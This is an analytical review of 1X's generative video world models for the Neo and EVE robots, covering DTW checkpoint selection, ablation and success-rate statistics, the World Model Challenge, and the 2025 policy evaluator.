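During training, engineers save copies of a model at intervals, called *checkpoints*, and the last one is not always the best. Jang and colleagues found that the right amount of training on robot recordings depended on the combination of model and dataset. With too little, the model generates the robot's arms incorrectly, and with too much, it may lose some of what it learned from the web.

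To compare checkpoints, 1X has each one generate a video of a task that the real Neo was recorded doing, then runs the IDM on that video to infer the actions. The best checkpoint is the one whose inferred actions are closest to the recorded ones. 1X measures closeness with *dynamic time warping* (DTW), which compares two sequences while allowing either to pause or stretch.

Suppose a recording shows one joint, the elbow, at five moments in time. The elbow bends to 30 degrees and stays there. Clip A shows the same movement starting one step late. Clip B starts on time but stops at 20 degrees.

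| | Elbow angle (degrees) | Step-by-step difference | DTW distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0, 10, 20, 30, 30 | | |
| Clip A | 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Clip B | 0, 10, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 20 |

Clip B is better by the step-by-step difference, which adds up the gaps at each moment. But if Neo executed clip B, its hand would stop short of the mug, while with clip A it would reach the mug slightly late.

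DTW first lines up the two sequences as closely as possible. For clip A, it matches the recording's single 0 with both of the clip's zeros, 10 with 10, 20 with 20, and both of the recording's 30s with the clip's single 30. Every pair is identical, so the distance is 0. For clip B, the closest match for each of the recording's two 30s is 20, so each adds 10 and the distance is 20.

To find the best alignment without trying every possibility, a computer fills in a table using the rule

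D(i, j) = |aᵢ − bⱼ| + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }

where a is the recorded sequence, b is the inferred one, and D(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i entries of a with the first j entries of b. The three terms in the brackets correspond to moving forward in a only, in b only, or in both. The DTW distance is the last entry, here D(5, 5). For a whole robot, aᵢ and bⱼ are lists of commands for all the joints, and the distance between the lists replaces |aᵢ − bⱼ|.

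This is a better test than asking which clips look good, because a clip can look fine and still produce the wrong commands. But DTW largely ignores speed, which matters when Neo pours from a mug, though not when it reaches for one. It also penalises a good left-handed grasp if the operator used the right hand.

1X's task recordings are also nearly all picking and placing. If 1X compared the clips with those recordings, it may have chosen the checkpoint that was best at moving things around a table, even if another was better at ironing.

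### What people thought of the videos

To test whether longer captions and egocentric video helped, 1X ran an *ablation*, which means removing an ingredient and checking what gets worse. It compared the full model with a version that skipped the egocentric stage, and with another that skipped it and also used the original short captions.

Each version generated clips from three sets of 500 starting pictures with prompts. Human annotators then accepted or rejected each clip based on whether it was physically plausible, whether it showed the task being completed, and whether the robot looked and moved like Neo.

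| Test set | Effect of longer captions | Effect of egocentric video |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks: mostly picking and placing, with clutter and awkward positions | Better | Neutral or negative |
| New tasks: whisking, pulling a tissue, picking the bigger object, using both hands | Better | Better |
| Unfamiliar scenes: picking up household objects in pictures made by an image generator | Better | Better |

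With 500 clips and an acceptance rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so a difference of more than about 6 points between two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. This ablation is therefore the more precise of 1X's two, although it measures only what people thought of the videos.

1X never tested egocentric video with short captions. The gain from upsampling captions therefore comes from comparing two versions without an egocentric stage, in which only the Neo recordings' captions could be improved. 1X introduced upsampling largely because egocentric captions were too brief, so the benefit in the full recipe may well be larger.

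1X suggests that egocentric video may dilute the training mix on tasks that the Neo recordings already cover well. Dilution would make more sense if 1X had mixed the two kinds of data, but it describes two successive stages, with the Neo recordings last. Perhaps the model keeps some human habits after the final stage, such as a way of reaching that suits a person slightly better than Neo.

Some of the improvement on new tasks may come from extra training on video of any kind, because the version with egocentric video trained on 900 more hours of footage. 1X could have checked this by training another version on 900 hours of third-person video, such as cooking programmes.

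Other groups have tested which kinds of training data matter. Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, trained one world-action model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video and another on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then gave both the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The model trained on egocentric video predicted a robot's actions better, especially on 25 tasks that were not among the demonstrations. Since the hours were equal, the kind of video must have mattered.

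On those 25 tasks, the error fell from 0.0234 with 100 hours of egocentric video to 0.0204 with 5,000 hours, dropping by roughly the same amount each time the hours doubled. If this holds for Neo, 1X could improve its model further by training on well over 900 hours of it. The world model *DreamDojo* was already trained on 44,000 hours of egocentric video, nearly 50 times as much as 1X's 900.

Ma and colleagues also saw improvement on familiar tasks, where 1X saw none. But their familiar tasks involved new objects and had only 100 demonstrations each, so human video had more room to help. They also labelled their footage with estimated hand movements, which 1X does not mention doing.

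*InternW0* (2026) reports results closer to 1X's. Adding about 50 hours of egocentric video to 50 hours of robot data raised success from 72.1% to 76.4% in scenes like those used for fine-tuning, and from 13.7% to 22.0% in randomised ones. Like 1X's ablation, this test added footage without removing any. *LAWM-3D* (2026) found that human video helped a robot world model more than robot video did, and that combining the two worked best.

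In *EgoWAM* (2026), a video model trained further on robot data alone generated an open grocery bag when the real one was closed, and the robot skipped opening it. When the training included egocentric video of people, the generated bag stayed closed until something opened it. Under open-loop control, an error like this would make Neo's whole attempt fail.

### What happened on the robot

1X then tested the same three versions on a real Neo. The tasks were steaming a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can and scrubbing a dish. Each version attempted each task 30 times in the same setting and on the same robot, for a total of 540 attempts.

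Grabbing chips was the only familiar task of the six, and all three versions did about equally well at it. This fits the idea that Neo's own recordings are enough for picking things up. Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they removed egocentric video from their VLA. It completed a simple first step, picking up a toy with the right arm, in 9 of 10 attempts without the video and 8 of 10 with it. But success on the whole three-step task rose from 2 of 10 without the video to 6 of 10 with it.

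1X found that changes which improved the videos generally improved the robot's success too. This is encouraging, but 30 attempts is a small sample. For success rates near 50%, the standard error is about 9 points, so two versions would have to differ by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. 1X also trained only one copy of each version, so the attempts don't show how much the results would change if it repeated the training or picked a different checkpoint.

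1X also states that the evaluation was not blind, so the people running the test could know which version was controlling Neo. They laid out the shirt before each attempt and decided afterwards whether a few uneven strokes counted as ironing. If they hoped the full model would win, they could easily have favored it slightly without meaning to. 1X could have fixed this with little effort by having someone else score the recordings without knowing which version had produced them.

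Scrubbing the dish showed the clearest difference. The two reduced versions misinterpreted the instruction and never succeeded, while the full model sometimes did. Scorer bias is less of a worry here, because a robot doing the wrong task is hard to mistake for one that is scrubbing. But a version that fails 30 times in a row could have a true success rate of nearly 10%. The full model would need about six successes in 30 attempts to make luck an unlikely explanation for the difference.

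## How well does it do tasks it was not trained on?

To see how often the full model succeeds, 1X had Neo attempt eight tasks 30 times each, with one generated video per attempt. Grabbing a bag of chips was the only task that resembled Neo's own recordings. The others were steaming a shirt, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can, scrubbing a dish, drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal.

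### Six tasks above zero, two at zero

1X published the results as a bar chart and printed figures on only two of the bars, drawing and pouring. Both are 0%, with Neo failing all 60 attempts. 1X calls these two tasks "challenging" in the text next to the chart. Neo had some success at each of the other six tasks, but 1X gives no numbers for them.

The tasks are also smaller than their names suggest. A clip lasts five seconds, which is enough for a few strokes of the iron but not for a whole shirt. 1X doesn't say what counted as a success, such as how far the door had to open, and scoring rules can change a result a good deal. For example, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) reports that DreamZero, a world-action model from NVIDIA, averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks with one type of robot arm but completed only 22.5% of its attempts.

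Drawing and pouring may have failed because they leave the least room for error. A steamer works anywhere near the cloth, and Neo can hook its fingers round the edge of a door at almost any height. But a pen held 5 mm above the paper draws nothing. Cereal tends to stick in the box and then fall out all at once, and the policy gets no new camera images until the movement is over.

The watering can doesn't fit this explanation very well, since using one normally involves pouring too. Perhaps water is easier because it starts flowing gradually and the spout directs it, or perhaps 1X scored that task more leniently.

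### How much 30 attempts can show

As with the reduced versions that never scrubbed the dish, 30 failures in a row rule out a true success rate much above 10% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), but not one of 3% or 5%. The error bars on 1X's chart don't convey this. They show one standard error, which the usual formula gives as

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed success rate and n the number of attempts. For p = 0 this is zero, however few attempts there were.

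The uncertainty is greater for success rates near 50%. A task with 15 successes in 30 attempts would have a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 68%. 1X describes the success rates as "stable" across different kinds of movement, but with intervals this wide, tasks with different true success rates could produce bars of similar height.

Measuring one task to within 5 percentage points would take about 380 attempts. 1X gave a similar estimate in 2025, writing that meaningful figures for a single version of a policy require "hundreds to thousands of samples". The January test reached the lower end of that range only across all eight tasks combined, with 240 attempts in total. At 17 seconds each, 380 attempts would take the robot less than two hours, although somebody would also have to lay out the shirt again after each one.

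Thirty attempts at one sliding door measure how reliably Neo opens that door. More attempts there would not show how well the skill transfers to other homes, where doors may be heavier or have a recessed handle that Neo's fingers don't fit into. For a household robot, ten attempts at each of 30 doors would be much more informative than 300 attempts at one.

### Picking the best of eight videos

Because Neo almost never succeeds after a bad clip, 1X tried generating several clips at once and executing the best. On the tissue task, Neo succeeded 30% of the time with one clip and 45% with the best of eight. 1X says a person can choose the clip, and suggests that a vision-language model could do this instead.

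1X does not say how many attempts this comparison involved. The eight-clip condition can't have had 30, because 13 successes would be 43% and 14 would be 47%, and the reported figure is 45%. Twenty attempts per condition would fit both figures, with 6 successes (30%) and 9 (45%). The 15-point gap would then be about one standard error, and even with 30 attempts per condition it would be only about 1.2. It would take nearly 80 attempts per condition for a gap this size to be unlikely to arise by chance. The improvement is plausible, since discarding a clip of Neo lifting the whole tissue box can hardly hurt, but its size is very uncertain.

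If the two percentages are taken at face value, they also suggest where the failures come from. Let g be the share of clips that are good and s the chance that Neo succeeds when it executes a good one. Assume that bad clips always fail and that the picker always finds a good clip if there is one. Then

g · s = 0.30

(1 − (1 − g)⁸) · s = 0.45

The solution is g ≈ 0.67 and s ≈ 0.45, so about two thirds of the clips are good, and Neo succeeds with a good clip slightly less than half the time. Out of 100 attempts with a single clip, about 33 would fail because of a bad clip, 37 would fail despite a good one, and 30 would succeed.

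On these assumptions, eight clips are more than Neo needs. Two would raise success to 40% and three to 43%. Even a hundred would not raise it past 45%, because nearly every attempt would then start from a good clip and the remaining failures would happen during execution. To go higher, 1X would have to improve something else, such as the accuracy of the commands or the ability to react when the tissue slips.

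But the picker may not be perfect. Suppose instead that each clip either always works when Neo executes it or never does, and that 30% of clips work. The chance that at least one of eight works would then be 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). A success rate of 45% would mean that the picker often chose a clip that looked right but contained an error too small to see. In that case, better selection could raise the success rate to as much as 94%.

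1X could test which account is closer to the truth by returning the tissue box to exactly the same place and having Neo execute the same clip ten times. A clip that works about half the time would suggest luck in the execution, while clips that always work or always fail would suggest hidden errors. Both probably contribute, because 1X reports errors of both kinds.

### When the video succeeds and Neo fails

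1X says its generated clips too often show the robot finishing the task. This is partly because the video model learns from captions that describe what happens in a video. It learns that a video captioned "a hand pulls a tissue from a box" usually shows the tissue coming out. When a prompt uses the same kind of sentence as a request, the model generates a video in which the robot completes the task.

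A plan should end in success, so this is not a fault in itself, but it becomes a problem when the motion in the video would not cause the result. For example, the video might show the fingers closing a centimetre short of the tissue and the tissue moving with the hand anyway. The IDM then infers commands that close the robot's hand on air.

World models that receive actions instead of a request can also wrongly predict success. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of such models with what real robots did. In one example, the robot failed to grasp a piece of fruit, but the model generated a successful grasp from the same starting picture and movements. 1X's 2025 evaluator also tended to overestimate success. So the wording of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that robot recordings selected for quality contain few failures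 for a model to learn from.

Neo also misjudges distances, because a single image doesn't determine the scale of a scene. A mug 8 cm wide and 50 cm away looks the same size as one 8.8 cm wide and 55 cm away. If the model generates a reach for the nearer mug when the real one is farther away, the reach will stop 5 cm short, but the video will still look right.

People and models can use an object's usual size to judge how far away it is, which works well for a standard mug and less well for something unfamiliar. Distance errors should therefore be more common with new objects, where 1X most wants the video model to help. 1X has not published success rates by object that would show whether this happens.

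1X says that training on Neo's recordings greatly reduced these errors, and that the remaining ones include mistakes in object consistency, geometry and contact. It doesn't say how many failures each type caused. Those numbers would be useful because the errors may need different fixes. A second camera could help with distance, for example, but wouldn't prevent a tissue from sticking to the hand without being touched.

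### Is the video wrong, or the translation?

A failed attempt does not show whether the video model or the IDM was at fault. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving the same IDM video from different sources. The tests used simulated tasks left out of the training data.

| What the simulated robot executed | Success on unseen LIBERO tasks |
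|---|---|
| The original recorded commands | 72.3% |
| Commands inferred from recorded video | 57.0% |
| Commands inferred from generated video | 0.3–0.4% |
| The same, counting a success if any of 50 tries worked | 4.6–5.9% |

The IDM lost some accuracy, but the generated video caused nearly all of the drop in performance. In the failures, Zhao and colleagues found convincing backgrounds but a badly drawn gripper, which looked flat or had its fingers in impossible positions. The IDM depends most on the gripper, though it fills so little of the picture that a viewer might hardly notice the errors. Choosing among more videos would not have fixed this system, because even 50 tries rarely included one that worked.

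Neo must have done much better than this on at least some new tasks, because 1X reported successes at ironing and opening a door. The two systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Perhaps the human footage was more useful for Neo's hands than it would be for a two-finger gripper.

*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA, a system that pairs an IDM with a video model of 14 billion parameters, the same size as 1X's. VERA succeeded 60% of the time on simple requests to a real robot arm, such as pushing or picking up an object. Its failures mostly came from the IDM. The generated video consistently showed the task completed, but the commands the IDM inferred were not accurate enough to reproduce it.

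VERA's IDM also becomes less accurate when little in the picture moves. If 1X's IDM has the same weakness, that could partly explain why Neo can't draw a smiley face, since pressing a pen onto paper changes very few pixels.

These results conflict on which stage is the bottleneck, so neither shows which one limits Neo. 1X could repeat Zhao and colleagues' test with little extra equipment. An operator would guide Neo through pouring cereal, the IDM would infer commands from the recorded video, and Neo would execute them with the box and bowl back in their original places. If Neo poured the cereal successfully, the generated videos would be the main problem, but if it spilled, better video would not be enough.

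If the videos are the problem, a training method from Zhao and colleagues could help. They passed each generated frame through the IDM during training and penalised the video model when the inferred action was wrong. This focused training on the gripper instead of the background. Success on the unseen LIBERO tasks rose from under 1% to 47.0% with one video model and 51.7% with another, close to the 57.0% from recorded video. 1X has described using its IDM to choose between finished versions of the model and to reject clips, but not to train the video model. The method seems well worth trying on Neo, although success in simulation with simple grippers doesn't guarantee that it would work with Neo's hands.

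### Three meanings of "new"

In its press release, 1X says Neo can handle objects and environments "it has never encountered before" and turn prompts into actions without prior examples. A task can be new to Neo in at least three ways. It may be missing from the recordings of Neo, from the 900 hours of egocentric video, or from the web video that the base model learned from.

The tests support the claim that Neo can do tasks missing from its own recordings. It opened a door and ironed part of a shirt, although the recordings showed almost entirely picking and placing. For two-handed tasks and interactions with people, 1X provides pairs of generated and real videos but no success rates, so the videos show that Neo can do these tasks but not how often it succeeds.

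1X has not said what people do in its 900 hours of egocentric video, but footage of people working with their hands probably includes some dishwashing. Only the version of the model trained on this video ever managed to scrub the dish. That may be because egocentric video teaches general skill with the hands, or because the model had watched many people scrub dishes. 1X could check quite easily by searching its detailed captions for words such as "scrub" and "iron" and publishing the counts.

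**Missing from web video.** None of the eight tasks comes close to showing that the model can do something missing from web video, because people film themselves doing all of them. Even for stranger tasks, outsiders usually can't check what was in the training data. In its toaster test of Veo 3.1, NVIDIA thought the original recording was very unlikely to be in the training data but could not verify it. Checking is even harder for 1X's model because its base model is unnamed.

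A better test would use a task that nobody is likely to have filmed. 1X could build a box whose lid opens only when someone presses one corner and slides the opposite side, then describe the trick in the prompt. If Neo opened it, the video model would have had to combine familiar movements in a new way. If Neo instead tugged at the lid as people do with ordinary boxes, it would probably be repeating what it had learned from the footage.

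Most customers would not care about this difference. They want help with chores that millions of people have filmed, and a robot that learns ironing from other people's videos saves 1X the work of teleoperating Neo through it. Commercially, the new tasks that matter most are therefore the ones missing from Neo's own recordings. But chief executive Bernt Børnich says in the release that Neo could eventually master "nearly anything you could think to ask", and tests on common chores offer little support for that.

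1X published no success rate for Neo in homes that were new to it. The unfamiliar scenes in the company's video ablation came from an image generator, so Neo had no real room to try the task in.

### The tests still missing

All the success rates for the 2026 policy come from 1X, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the tests. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) advise against assuming that a robot can transfer a skill to new objects or places unless someone has explicitly demonstrated the transfer. They name 1X among the companies that derive actions from generated video. They also write that Neo's demonstration of watering plants did not appear to be autonomous, but they don't specify the demonstration, so it may not be the January test.

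Their definition of watering plants demands much more than a five-second clip. The robot has to water plants and pots of different shapes and sizes, including ones not seen in training, without wetting the furniture. The demonstrations they count as covering the basic task include picking up the can and going to the plant. Each of 1X's tests covers at most one part of this, and the company has not reported how often Neo can combine several parts.

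Rivière and Denain suggest that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at about $20,000, which is Neo's price. Thirty attempts are barely enough to demonstrate such reliability even if all of them succeed, because a robot with a true success rate of 90% would succeed 30 times in a row about 4% of the time. If one attempt failed, the test would not be enough to show that the robot's reliability is above 90%.

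Some other companies have much stronger evidence of reliability, though for narrower work. Rivière and Denain report that a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%. That robot was well practiced at its task, whereas 1X was testing what Neo could do without practice. The results are hard to compare, but they show how far Neo still has to go after it first succeeds at a chore.

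1X also compared its policy only with reduced versions of itself. Without results from a different policy on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of Neo's success depends on generating video. The obvious comparison is a VLA trained on the same Neo recordings. It might fail at every new task, which would strengthen 1X's case considerably, or it might open the sliding door about as often as 1X's policy does.

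Such a comparison should also check whether the robot is following the request. In tests of DreamZero, VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, and they earned credit for partial progress by doing so. If a bag of chips is the only object in front of Neo, the robot will pass even if it ignores the prompt and grabs whatever it sees. 1X could test for this by putting the chips, a dish and a sponge on the same table and changing only the prompt.

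## What did 1X's earlier world models do?

1X first built world models to test robots rather than control them. The model it presented in September 2024 took camera images and a planned series of movements and generated video of what would probably happen next. Its 2025 evaluator did the same and also predicted whether the robot would succeed at its task.

### Why test a robot in generated video?

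Suppose 1X trains a new policy and wants to know whether it beats the old one at 1,000 household tasks. Testing both policies on a real robot takes a long time, and the results may not stay valid. In its September 2024 post, 1X describes a T-shirt-folding model whose performance got worse over 50 days. The company says small changes in the background or lighting can cause this even when the model stays the same. After such changes, 1X can't repeat the old experiment under the same conditions.

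In slides for the CVPR 2025 computer vision conference, 1X argued that a company needs to predict how much its robots will improve before it spends heavily on data and computing power. The slides cite robotics experiments in which a larger model or more data did not help.

Engineers can also test policies in conventional physics simulators, but somebody has to build every object by hand. Most of these simulators work best with rigid objects such as wooden blocks, and a cardboard box of paper coffee filters is very hard to simulate. 1X wanted a simulator that would learn from recordings how such objects behave.

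The recordings came from EVE, an older, wheeled 1X humanoid. Over a year, 1X gathered thousands of hours of EVE handling objects and interacting with people. The post describes this work as taking place "in homes and offices", but according to VentureBeat's *1X releases generative world models to train robots*, Jang said all of the data came from 1X's own offices. The model may therefore have had little training on data from lived-in homes.

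Starting from the same images, the 2024 model could generate video of EVE going to the left door, going to the right door or playing air guitar, depending on the commands it received. If the commands made EVE grasp one box, that box moved and the others stayed put. But the physics was unreliable. In one clip a spoon fell when the gripper let go, but in another a plate stayed in the air. Objects sometimes changed colour or vanished. When 1X put EVE in front of a mirror, the generated reflection did not copy the robot's movements. 1X published these as examples, without error rates.

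### The 1X World Model Challenge

1X also invited outsiders to work on the problem through a public competition. It first released the data in June 2024, and the dataset grew to over 100 hours of EVE recordings. The project's documentation lists tracks for compression, sampling and evaluation, with $10,000 each for the first two.

In the compression track, a model received 16 images taken half a second apart and had to predict the next one. It did not predict pixels. A separate program had turned each image into a 16 × 16 grid of *tokens*, each with 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible values, and the model assigned a probability to every value. Its loss was the average of

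−ln(probability assigned to the correct token)

so a lower loss meant better predictions. Guessing at random gives 12.48. 1X's two baseline models scored 8.99 and 8.79, and the prize was for the first entry to reach 8.0.

The track's name comes from the standard result in information theory that better predictions allow shorter files. Storing a token without any prediction takes 18 bits. Using the better baseline's predictions, it takes about 12.7 bits on average, and with a loss of 8.0 it would take 11.5 bits.

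The sampling track asked for an actual picture of the future. 1X announced it in November 2024 together with 100 hours of raw video. The judges compared the generated picture with the real one using the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

Here MAX is the highest pixel value and MSE is the average squared error per pixel. A higher PSNR is better, and 20 decibels (dB) corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the brightness range.

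In the evaluation track, entrants would receive several policies and use a world model to rank them from best to worst, without running a robot. 1X called this problem its "holy grail", and the other two tracks were steps towards solving it.

Before the main competitions in 2025, 1X's Jack Monas, posting as jmonas, updated the challenge page with two rule changes. The sampling target moved from half a second ahead to two seconds, and models could now use the robot's future actions. The longer target requires a model to predict where the commands take the arm, whereas a robot moves so little in half a second that a model can do well by nearly copying the last frame.

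OpenDriveLab, a research group that organises robotics and driving competitions, ran the challenge with 1X at two computer vision conferences, first CVPR and then ICCV. Each round had a $3,000 champion's prize. A team from Duke University won at CVPR, and a team called Revontuli won at ICCV and also took a $5,000 innovation award. Both rounds ranked teams only on compression and sampling.

| Team | Sampling (higher is better) | Compression loss (lower is better) |
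|---|---|---|
| Duke | 21.56 dB | 7.50 |
| Revontuli | 23.00 dB | 6.64 |

These compression losses cannot be compared with the earlier target of 8.0 because 1X had switched to NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer. The sampling scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 8% and 7% of the brightness range.

*Generative World Modelling for Humanoids* (Mereu, Scannell and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Revontuli team adapted Wan 2.2, an open video model with 5 billion parameters pretrained on internet-scale data, and reached first place in 36 hours. *Effective World Modeling for Humanoid Robots* (Liu, Chu and Chen) describes how Duke's team started from a much smaller model pretrained on property videos and trained it for about a month. Hardware explains part of the difference, since Revontuli used 32 of NVIDIA's B200 data-centre processors and Duke used eight much slower workstation cards.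 The training times are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for starting with a large video model, as 1X later did for the 2026 policy.

The competition also revealed a problem with PSNR. Suppose a mug will end up on either the left or the right, and a model can't tell which. If it picks the wrong side, it makes large errors in both places. If it generates a faint, half-transparent mug on each side, its errors are smaller. PSNR is based on squared errors, so small errors lower it very little. For a pixel that is equally likely to be black or white, guessing either one gives an average squared error of 0.5. Guessing grey, which is never correct, gives 0.25 and a PSNR 3 dB higher.

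Both teams used this. Liu and colleagues gained about 1.6 dB by blurring their pictures and adjusting the colours. Mereu and colleagues found it better to average many predictions, which mostly blurs the moving parts, such as EVE's arms. Averaging 20 predictions rather than using one raised their test score from 21.05 to 22.42 dB. It also made the images look less realistic, worsening their score on a standard measure of realism from 40 to 91 on the validation data (lower is better).

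The arms and the objects they touch matter most when judging a robot from video. If the gripper and a mug next to it are both half-transparent, a viewer can't tell whether the robot picked up the mug. Mereu and colleagues write that the best way to generate predictions for decision-making is still an open question.

### How the 2025 evaluator worked

1X was working on how to evaluate robot policies, and published its results on 16 June 2025. The policies it wanted to test included versions of Redwood, Neo's control software. One round of training can produce dozens of checkpoints, and 1X needed days or weeks to test a single policy fully in varied homes. 1X also found that how well a checkpoint imitated its human operators typically had little relation to success on the robot, so it could not choose checkpoints by that measure alone.

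The evaluator received a few real camera frames and the exact commands that a policy wanted to carry out. It then generated a four-second clip of the result and a number that predicted success or failure. In the notation used for the 2026 policy:

(v, V) ~ p(v, V | x, a)

Here x stands for the camera frames, a for the commands, v for the video and V for the value. To score a policy, 1X could start from a set of recorded scenes, let the policy choose its actions in each, and check how often the evaluator predicted success. A second policy could start from exactly the same scenes, with every mug in the same place, which is hard to arrange in a real kitchen.

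According to the accompanying technical report, 1X trained the model first on web video and then on recordings of its robots, some teleoperated and some autonomous. The evaluator converted images and actions into an internal code before making predictions, so 1X could train it on both EVE and Neo together, even though their joints differ.

1X labelled the last frame of each attempt +1 for a success or −1 for a failure, and gave earlier frames values closer to zero:

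Vₜ = ±γᵀ⁻ᵗ

where T is the last frame, t is the current one and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.9, the last frames of a failed attempt would have the values −0.81, −0.9 and −1, and the value ten frames before the end would be −0.35. Early in an attempt, when the outcome is still open, the value is near zero. As Neo's fingers miss the handle, it should fall towards −1.

### Air fryers, cubes and shelves

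1X tested the evaluator on attempts at three tasks:

- **Airfryer (Neo):** The right hand pulls out the tray of an air fryer, the left hand picks up an object from a cutting board and drops it in, and the right hand pushes the tray back. One mistake anywhere counts as a failure.
- **Arcade (EVE):** The robot grasps an object and drops it through an opening in the top of a station.
- **Shelf (EVE):** The robot moves an object to the section of a shelf that an operator names, often passing it from one gripper to the other. The object has to end up standing upright.

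The evaluator's *prediction accuracy* is how often it correctly predicted success or failure for attempts left out of its training data. Random guessing would score 50%.

For the Airfryer and Arcade tasks, 1X trained versions of its world model on between 10% and 100% of the available recordings, always with equal numbers of successes and failures. Accuracy rose with more data on both tasks. With little data, the generated videos showed the air fryer and its tray as one solid object, so the whole appliance slid off the counter when Neo pulled the handle. With more data, only the tray came out.

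1X tested whether recordings of a different task would improve its evaluator for Shelf. An evaluator trained on about 216 million tokens of Shelf video reached 63.06% accuracy. When 1X added 1.46 billion tokens of Arcade video, nearly seven times as much, accuracy rose to 71.17%. Both tasks involve the same robot grasping and releasing things, so some of what the model learned from Arcade plausibly carried over to Shelf.

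1X does not give the size of the test set. The smallest set that could produce both percentages has 111 attempts, with 70 correct predictions before and 79 after, though a set of 222 would also fit. With 111 attempts, the improvement is nine more correct predictions, or about 1.3 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent. The comparison would be somewhat more reliable if both versions judged the same attempts, as they probably did. The benefit is therefore plausible, but 8 points is a rough estimate.

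This experiment also does not show how Arcade recordings compare with an equal amount of extra Shelf data, which would probably have helped more. Both tasks used EVE, so the experiment does not show how much old EVE data helps with predictions about Neo.

### Why the evaluator needed failures

1X compared training data from teleoperation, robots moving about without a task, videos of people, and robots working autonomously. It found that data from autonomous attempts improved prediction accuracy most, and that including the failed attempts was critical.

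Without failures in its training data, the model was biased towards success. In its videos, objects shifted into more convenient positions, grippers picked up things that were out of reach, and obstacles got in the way less than they should have. For example, if a model trains only on successful grasps, a cube rises every time a gripper closes near it, so training doesn't teach the model how close the gripper must be.

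1X found that failures staged by operators had obvious biases and did not help the model spot difficult failures. For example, an operator asked to miss a cube might miss by 10 cm, whereas a policy attempting the task might miss by 5 mm or knock the cube with a knuckle on the way in. The model needs training data that includes these near misses because they look the most like successes.

1X published no accuracy figures for the different data sources, so the size of the effect is unknown. But autonomous failures are easier to collect, because an unreliable robot produces many of them without an operator in a headset.

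### Can 70% accuracy pick the better policy?

1X says that a world model with 70% accuracy can still pick the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. It does not show the calculation or say how many simulated trials this takes, so the following is a reconstruction.

Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and the other 45%, and that the evaluator is right about 70% of successes and 70% of failures. Out of 100 attempts by each policy, it would predict the following:

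| | Better policy | Worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 60 | 45 |
| Successes correctly predicted | 42 | 31.5 |
| Failures mistaken for successes | 12 | 16.5 |
| Total predicted successes | 54 | 48 |

The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 6. An evaluator with accuracy A multiplies the gap by 2A − 1, which is 0.4 here. The better policy still scores higher on average, but random variation can more easily obscure a smaller gap.

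With n trials per policy and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). To pick the better policy 90% of the time, the gap has to be 1.28 standard errors:

0.06 = 1.28 × √(0.5/n)

This gives n ≈ 230 simulated trials per policy. With real trials, the gap is the full 0.15 and n ≈ 37. So 1X's claim is reasonable if it runs a few hundred simulations. With ten simulations per policy, the evaluator would pick the better policy about 61% of the time.

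At this accuracy, it takes roughly six simulated trials to replace one real trial. That works well for 1X, since a computer can run simulations overnight and nobody has to reset the objects between trials. The number of simulated trials needed to replace a real one falls quickly as accuracy rises, from 25 at 60% to fewer than three at 80%. Even a modest gain in accuracy therefore helps. Going from 63.06% to 71.17% on Shelf would cut the number of simulations needed for the same decision from about 535 to 204.

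The number of trials needed depends just as much on the real gap between checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run may differ by only 5 points, and telling them apart would then take about 2,050 trials of each with the evaluator, or about 330 of each on a real robot.

1X adds that comparing the policies is more reliable when both start from identical scenes. This is right, because neither policy can win by getting easier scenes. The figure of 230 may therefore be too high.

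Asymmetric errors can have the same effect. An evaluator that correctly labels 90% of successes but labels half of all failures as successes also shrinks the gap to 6 points. A general bias towards success raises both scores but does little harm to the ranking.

A bias that favours one policy is much worse. Suppose the weaker policy often closes its gripper just short of the object, and the evaluator tends to miss this kind of failure. If it counts 41% of that policy's failures as successes, instead of 30%, the two policies get the same score. Above 41%, the weaker policy scores higher, and running more simulations only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. Checking some of the rankings on a real robot helps guard against this.

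### The blind tests

1X checked this on a real robot using the Arcade task. Each run lasted ten minutes, and staff reset the cube after three failed grasps in a row or when the robot could not recover. In each experiment, all the policies ran on the same robot in the same place. The tests were double-blind, a randomly selected policy ran each time, and the results were added up afterwards. This was a better design than the unblinded one 1X later used for the 2026 policy.

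1X scored each policy as

(successes − 3 × resets + 0.3 × attempts) / attempts

For example, 40 attempts with 20 successes and 2 resets give (20 − 6 + 12)/40 = 0.65. As printed, the formula doesn't reward more frequent attempts, though 1X says it does. Dividing 0.3 × attempts by attempts adds 0.3 to every policy's score, regardless of speed. A robot working at half the speed, with 20 attempts, 10 successes and 1 reset, also scores 0.65. This doesn't affect which policy was more reliable.

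The evaluator's predictions agreed with real tests in several comparisons. It predicted that policies would do better with *proprioception*, meaning information about the robot's own joint positions, and the real tests showed the same trend. It also scored a policy with a larger image encoder, ViT-L, above one with the smaller ViT-B, and the larger one did better on the robot. Across four policy designs, it scored one way of choosing actions from a policy's output slightly above another, and 1X says this generally held in reality too. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still come out ahead in all four comparisons by chance one time in eight, although each comparison covered several checkpoints.

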